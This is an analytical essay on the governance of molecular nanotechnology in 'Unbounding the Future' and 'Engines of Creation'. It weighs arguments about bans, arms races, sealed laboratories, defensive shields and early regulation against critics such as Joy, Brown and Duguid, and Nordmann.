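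Ownership could also stay concentrated while production spread out, because a home factory still needs land, energy and designs. Gubrud thought the new technology might make existing inequalities permanent and leave city dwellers without work or any prospect of improving their position. Poor countries that had lived by selling labour or raw materials would depend on richer ones for access to the technology, perhaps in exchange for political concessions. People whose labour nobody needs can also no longer resist by refusing to work. Economic decentralisation therefore doesn't prevent political domination, and in this respect could make it easier.

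Drexler had made a harsher version of this argument in *Engines of Creation*. In the section of chapter 11 called "Engines of Power", he argued that states had always needed people because their power depended on human labour. Replicators and artificial intelligence would end that need. A state could fill a country with listening devices and have machines follow the conversations, use advanced medical technology to alter its subjects, or discard them and let robots do their work. He concluded that it would be too dangerous to let an oppressive state take the lead.

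If so, it matters greatly who develops assemblers first. The 1986 book called whoever did so the "leading force" and considered how it might use its lead to keep rivals from catching up. In its Afterword, *Unbounding the Future* instead favors "balanced international progress" over dominance by any nation. The change is smaller than it looks, because the democracies in its cooperative scenario still hold a decisive lead and shut out the dictators, which makes them a leading force with several members. This protects the members from one another, but people in the excluded countries would have to trust the whole group.

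Gubrud doubted that any one country would get so far ahead. A nation that spent heavily to be first would gain a lead of at most a few years, in which it would have to decide whether to impose a world order or wait for its rivals to catch up. He thought leaders would hesitate to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and that those of a democracy would balk at starting any unprovoked war. But their rivals could not count on that restraint, and he considered their fear of attack the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

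Measures against secret weapons could themselves become a means of oppression, since a system able to find a hidden weapons laboratory could also find a dissident's printing press. Peterson and colleagues compare the monitoring needed to stop biological or molecular weapons with that of a pervasive surveillance state. They reject top-down surveillance because governments tend to abuse it, and they note that having everyone watch everyone would destroy privacy. They prefer automatic monitoring that reveals information to people only when it detects something the parties have agreed to look for. This might work if the software were secure and nobody could secretly change what it looks for, but they admit it would be difficult to build.

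### Artificial intelligence in the two books

*Engines of Creation* presents both replicators and artificial intelligence as threats to people and to life on Earth. The chapters on danger in the 1991 book hardly mention AI. Chapter 11 says that the designer of a future AI with rights should be responsible for supporting it, and chapter 12 mentions that "smart machines" might speed up work on defences. This gap weakens the book's account of power. A government with molecular factories but no machines that could replace people would still need engineers, soldiers and police, some of whom might refuse its orders. Such refusals will matter much less once machines can do those jobs.

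Gubrud brought AI back into the argument. He thought people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. AI that could do their work would remove that limit, he argued, and could lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable. He most feared assemblers arriving after advanced AI, because the step from the first breakthrough to full-scale deployment would then probably be too fast to control.

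Peterson and colleagues also treat advanced nanotechnology as decades away and less urgent than cyberattacks, biological attacks and AI. For AI, they favour many systems that serve different owners and check one another over a single dominant system with carefully chosen goals. This resembles the preference for balance over dominance in the Afterword. Both approaches risk an arms race like the one in chapter 13, which begins with several powers of roughly equal strength.

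## Preparing before the technology exists

In chapter 12 of *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit think the decision to try to stop molecular manufacturing should depend on whether the attempt would "make things better", not on whether the world would be better off without assemblers. Stopping development would be the simplest response if the technology could set off an arms race that nobody wants, and they admit its appeal to anyone who thinks human institutions too incompetent to handle the technology. But a person who wishes that nobody would ever build an assembler could still oppose a campaign against them if it left the work to more dangerous people.

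### The case against a ban

The first premise of *Unbounding the Future* is that many kinds of research lead to nanotechnology. Chemists, biologists, computer designers and physicists are all gaining finer control of matter, for medical, commercial and military reasons, so stopping research in one field would not stop it in the others. The tools are also cheap. Chapter 13 mentions a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, built for an American high-school science fair in the 1980s.

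The book's second premise is that many countries could do the work. By its count in 1991, at least eight nations could launch satellites and at least seven had exploded nuclear devices. The book adds that when American regulators delay a new drug, companies move the research abroad. A complete ban would have to hold in the United States, Western Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union, China, Iran, Iraq and the part of Colombia controlled by the Medellín drug cartel, and eventually it would have to stop teenagers tinkering in garages in Pittsburgh.

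The third premise is that an incomplete ban would drive research into more secretive hands. A moderately successful ban would push it out of public universities and into corporate and military laboratories. A more successful one would push it out of companies and into classified programmes. If the ban ended most of those too, the remaining ones would belong to the most repressive governments. Campaigners would also have to dwell on weapons to win support. This would give every defence ministry a reason to start a secret project, so fear of an arms race could help to cause one.

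The argument against a ban depends mostly on this third premise. "Unbounding the Future" says that only a total ban would succeed, but that doesn't follow from the claim that somebody will build assemblers eventually, because a delay might be worth having. The book defends its own regulations on the ground that delay is valuable. To reject an incomplete ban, it needs to show that the time gained would be worse than useless, because open researchers and negotiators would have dropped out while secret programmes continued. That is plausible once governments believe assemblers are close, but less so before then, since few defence ministries will spend heavily on a machine that their scientific advisers consider impossible.

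Richard Slaughter, a futures researcher, complained in a review of *Engines of Creation* published by Foresight International that Drexler had taken the technology's inevitability for granted. In Drexler's account, he wrote, the technology advances rapidly while politics doesn't change, and nobody gets to ask whether we need anything so destabilising. *Unbounding the Future* does argue for inevitability, but it doesn't address Slaughter's question about need. It also puts the rise of nanotechnology perhaps ten to twenty years away. Thirty-five years later, nobody has built an assembler, though no ban prevented it. Even if the technology is inevitable, it may be slow enough to arrive that a decision to delay it further would matter.

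### Too much enthusiasm and too much fear

*Unbounding the Future* includes two scenarios in chapter 13 that test the extremes of public opinion. Both begin just after laboratories have built primitive assemblers. In the first, everybody is delighted. Environmentalists want to replace dirty industry, manufacturers want better tools, patients want cures, and after a peaceful decade people have forgotten that anyone might have bad motives. Laboratories and hobby shops around the world use assemblers to build better assemblers. New products appear, followed by weapons, and finally a military research group "with more cleverness than sense" builds a replicator that eats everything.

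*Unbounding the Future* calls this story absurd, partly because people had already published warnings. It argues that since the 1960s only state-controlled presses have praised new technologies uncritically. This is a fair point about newspapers, but the catastrophe in the story requires only one reckless military laboratory, which could exist in a country with many critics. The story also conflicts with the book's view that armed forces have almost no reason to build such a machine.

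In the second story, fear leads legislatures to pass laws against nanotechnology. Environmentalists see it as one more way to do harm, disarmament groups present it as almost purely military, and threatened industries and unions join the opposition. But researchers have already published their methods, and governments that have heard for years about the technology's military potential cannot be sure that their rivals have stopped, so they set up secret programmes. Small extremist groups, facing less competition, start their own projects. After some quiet years, destruction comes from a source that no democracy controls.

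The authors hope this story will prove absurd too, but they say so with much less confidence. It illustrates their third premise well, but its timing favours their conclusion because the ban comes after assemblers exist and the instructions are public, when a ban is least likely to work. An agreement made twenty years earlier, before anyone knew how to build an assembler, would face different problems, but neither story includes one.

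### Relinquishment

Drexler had examined the alternatives more systematically in chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*. He argued that if some researchers refused to do dangerous work, others would carry it on. Laws in one country or alliance would give the lead to a state whose citizens had no power to pass such laws. A worldwide agreement would be very hard to verify, and suppression by force would amount to conquering the world. He then considered going ahead with the technology, either alone, under a balance of power, or jointly. His final strategy aimed at defence and combined several of these approaches, including delaying the most threatening developments.

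In an April 2000 article in *Wired*, Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, returned to the options Drexler had rejected and called for giving up research on the most dangerous self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He had reread *Engines of Creation* and found some of its safeguards naive. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up its biological weapons. The country had done so because such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy, so the country that invents them ends up less safe. Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

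Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave a reply close to the position of *Unbounding the Future*. His *Promise and Peril* (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and should be handled through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid rejected that inevitability in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought Joy had made the mistake of technological determinism, predicting society's future from the technology alone. In 1940 a Caltech physicist had promised cars with uranium engines the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Costs, protests, regulators and engineering problems had all hindered nuclear power.

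Brown and Duguid's best recent example was genetically modified food, which both supporters and opponents considered unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years protesters, regulators and shoppers had curbed it. One company that had earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces turned up in other crops. Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated threats lead to harmful remedies, as when Malthus's fears about population helped to justify harsh laws against the English poor. They considered nanotechnology to be still at the design stage, with no detailed route from simulation to working systems.

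This answer to Joy also weakens the 1991 case. If public opposition can slow a profitable technology without a worldwide ban, then partial resistance is not pointless. But genetically modified food was vulnerable because its makers needed customers, which a weapons laboratory doesn't. The same pressure could therefore stop civilian work and leave military work alone, as "Unbounding the Future" warns. Modified crops have also spread widely since 2001, which suggests that public pressure can slow and redirect a technology more easily than stop it.

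Arms control has a similar record. Chapter 13 of *Unbounding the Future* notes that the ability to build nuclear weapons spread from one country to two in 49 months, and to three more in the next fifteen years. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, count only ten states that had ever built such weapons, and only two that ran an open-ended arms race. Five countries acquired the bomb in its first 19 years, and only five more in the following half-century. Treaties, alliances and export controls helped slow the spread, but so did the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium, and molecular manufacturing might have no such bottleneck. No treaty prevented the invention of the bomb. The record suggests that not every capable country will build a dangerous technology, but it gives less reason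 to think that none will.

### Approved products and sealed laboratories

"Unbounding the Future" rejects a ban and proposes rules to keep dangerous machines out of circulation. It argues that the rules should cause legitimate workers little trouble, because harsh ones would drive people underground. Chapter 12 proposes dividing nanomachines into approved products and experimental devices. Once a device passed inspection, anybody could make it cheaply with a limited assembler, a machine that builds only approved products. Neither the assembler nor its products could copy themselves. People could have supercomputers and remarkable running shoes for little more than a royalty to the designer, so they would not need to break the rules to get them.

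The system depends on inspectors noticing what products can do together. *Unbounding the Future* predicts that if anyone were free to build anything, somebody would eventually combine ordinary nanodevices into a dangerous replicator. Two harmless products could pass inspection separately and still supply the parts for a forbidden machine. Inspectors would have to test each new product in combination with everything already on the market, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of products.

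Experimenters would use sealed assembler laboratories, which Drexler introduced in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Freitas and Merkle credit that book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. It described a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb that plugged into a home computer. In *Unbounding the Future*, a researcher in Texas might run experiments, even dangerous ones, over a network in a laboratory in Maine, and only information would come out.

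The wall makes this less reckless than it sounds. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times as thick as a device one micron across, equivalent to a 20-kilometre wall for a person two metres tall. The book's comparison with a wall "kilometers thick" is therefore sound, but its claim that the wall would be just as hard to penetrate needs further argument, because a machine that can place atoms might also remove them. If one arm removed a million atoms a second, the speed the book gives for a replicator's arm when building, it would need about 55 years to cut a tunnel one micron square through a centimetre of diamond. A hundred arms working side by side would need about seven months. That should leave plenty of time for an alarm, and a spark of static electricity could incinerate the device.

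Information could escape much more easily. A researcher who had perfected a weapon inside a sealed laboratory could take the design home and build it there if he had an unrestricted assembler. Sealed laboratories are therefore safe only while everyone outside them has limited assemblers. *Engines of Creation* dealt with this by suggesting that the first developers hide their records of how they made assemblers, so that people could use the technology without learning how to recreate it. The 1991 chapter leaves out that proposal, which would conflict with its hope that researchers in many countries will publish openly. Hiding the records would be pointless once those researchers had published.

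"Unbounding the Future" proposes that sealed laboratories keep their customers' work secret, as a Swiss bank would, while assuring regulators that nothing but information leaves. This secrecy creates another difficulty, because an inspector who may check the walls but not the experiments cannot tell a medical project from a weapons project. The arrangement still helps, because any unrestricted assembler found outside a sealed laboratory would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for.

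### Buying time for a defence

These controls don't have to last forever. "Unbounding the Future" assumes that someone will eventually escape them and build new weapons, and it describes regulation as a way to buy time for defences. The hope is that by then, several decades of peaceful work, or a few years with help from smart machines, will have produced medical machines that act as an improved immune system and devices that protect ecosystems. Engineers might adapt both to fight hostile nanomachines. The book calls this by far the greatest challenge it discusses and says that failure "could mean disaster". It adds that any critic who calls the book optimistic has failed to understand the paragraph containing this warning.

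In 1986 Drexler called such a defence an active shield. It would work somewhat like white blood cells, seeking out and destroying dangerous replicators of every kind. He recognised that its designers would face intelligent opponents as well as nature, and he compared their task to running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale. Sealed laboratories would be the obvious place for this work, because one team could build attackers and another could try to stop them without releasing the attackers or the defences.

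Joy objected that a shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. He went too far in writing that nothing could prevent this, because most people's immune systems don't attack their own bodies. But those systems evolved through countless failures, and the designers of a planetary shield could not risk even one at full scale. They would also have to persuade other countries that a network of machines able to destroy unfamiliar devices anywhere was not a weapon.

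Delay helps the defence only if people use it to work on shields faster than others work on weapons, because attackers also learn as general knowledge of molecular machines grows. The selective delay proposed in 1986 is therefore a more useful idea than delay alone.

### Rules that come too early or too late

If defences may take decades, preparation should start early. In its Afterword, "Unbounding the Future" says that putting nanotechnology into the planning process is "overdue", but that drafting regulations and lobbying Congress are "premature". Chapter 12 argues that broad international regulation will be impossible until the technology exists and people can see its results.

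The two positions are compatible if planning means learning, building relationships and working out policies in advance, and passing laws later. Rules written in 1991 for machines that nobody knew how to build might well have regulated the wrong things. But if mass production can follow a prototype within days, governments that wait for results before negotiating may have to start when the danger is greatest and the leading country has the most to lose by agreeing.

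The claim of impossibility is also too strong. In 1967 countries agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, before anyone had done so, and in 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. These were narrow bans on weapons that few governments badly wanted, so they don't show that broad international controls on molecular manufacturing were possible in 1991. They do suggest that countries could agree on a narrow treaty, perhaps against replicators that can live in the wild, before anyone builds the first assembler.

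Drexler gave another answer in a later afterword to *Engines of Creation*. He argued that serious public debate would begin only when serious development did, and that an early start would make progress slower, because the tools would be poorer. Suppose a project begun in 1990 would take thirty years and one begun in 2010 would take ten. Both would finish in 2020, but the first would allow thirty years of debate and the second only ten. The argument depends on the finishing date staying roughly the same. If the early project finished in 2005, people would have fifteen years of debate instead of ten, but fifteen fewer years to improve everything else, including relations between the great powers. His premise about debate is also doubtful, since he had started one himself before any serious development had begun.

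### Whether to worry about it now

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science in Darmstadt, thinks such debates can start much too early. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticises arguments that begin with a possibility ("if this technology arrives") and move on to a consequence that calls for action now, so that readers forget the "if". One of his examples is the claim that, if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare for an age of global abundance. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to change it. He argues that ethical concern is scarce and should not be wasted on implausible futures. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* similarly argues that worrying about something that may never happen leaves less attention for other problems.

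*Unbounding the Future* also treats concern as scarce, but it argues that people neglect the long term. Its Afterword estimates that 99.9 percent of human effort and attention goes to short-term matters or to plans for a future with twentieth-century technology. If that is even roughly right, a few more people could study assemblers without taking much away from other causes. Nordmann worries mostly about the smaller pool of ethicists and public funds available for new technologies, where a fashionable speculation can displace much other work.

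Nordmann's criticism does apply to one argument in the Afterword. *Unbounding the Future* argues there that if nanotechnology were impossible, somebody would have found the fatal error and everyone would have heard of it, so the idea is probably sound. But a proposal can fail because of many practical difficulties without containing one fatal error. He objects to making sceptics disprove a future that its supporters have yet to make credible.

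Umbrello and Baum reply that the technology is less speculative than he thinks, since ribosomes already assemble proteins from molecular instructions and microscopes can place single atoms. They also borrow two arguments from the philosopher Rebecca Roache. The first is that a young technology is easier to govern because no large industry or profession yet depends on it, so early information about its dangers is especially valuable, even though it is harder to get. The second is that an unlikely outcome can deserve attention if enough is at stake.

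The argument for early governance is the most persuasive because it gives a reason to act now even if assemblers aren't close. High stakes alone are a weaker reason, since they would justify worrying about any imaginable catastrophe. Umbrello and Baum evidently agree, because they set aside gray goo as too unlikely to affect their assessment. They weigh the probable effects of molecular manufacturing on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, artificial intelligence and space travel, and tentatively find a net benefit, mainly because cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide could limit climate change. They attach no numbers and concede that larger risks from violent groups or AI could reverse the result. Solar panels have also become much cheaper since 2018 without molecular manufacturing, which reduces one of the benefits they counted on.

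In *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann (2008) finds an "implied threat" in announcements that everything will change and people had better brace themselves. He draws on Armin Grunwald, a German researcher in technology assessment, who distinguishes a future people can only predict, one they can shape, and one that is open but that nobody can shape at will. Grunwald holds that people who have to act must assume they can shape the technology, whatever an observer might conclude. *Unbounding the Future* assumes that people can shape how nanotechnology arrives but not whether it does, which leaves the public free to discuss everything about the technology except refusing it.

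### What the Afterword asks of its readers

The programme in the Afterword is modest compared with the dangers. The main task for now is to spread information. The Afterword asks readers to introduce the idea of nanotechnology to organisations they belong to, so that environmental groups, medical associations, unions, churches and arms-control analysts will have worked out their policies before they need them. The authors want the public to understand enough to let politicians make sensible decisions and to punish bad ones. They also ask readers to lend the book to friends and contact the Foresight Institute.

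"Unbounding the Future" asks research groups to choose projects that lead towards molecular engineering, and students to combine physics, chemistry and engineering. It estimates that a primitive assembler would take a mixed team several years and probably cost no more than a tenth of one space shuttle flight. It encourages people of goodwill to join in, because technical experts have a disproportionate influence on policy. This could put careful people in the right laboratories, but it also speeds up the technology that other readers are preparing for. Slaughter had made the same complaint about the Foresight Institute, which he thought confused foresight with advocacy.

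The Afterword also calls for grass-roots groups, and suggests that a few thousand people ready to write five letters each to Congress "in some crucial year" could decide whether the world survives a shortsighted law. However, it doesn't explain how they would recognise that year. If they agreed in advance on a milestone, such as the first machine that can build a working copy of its own arm, they would know when to move from planning to lobbying.
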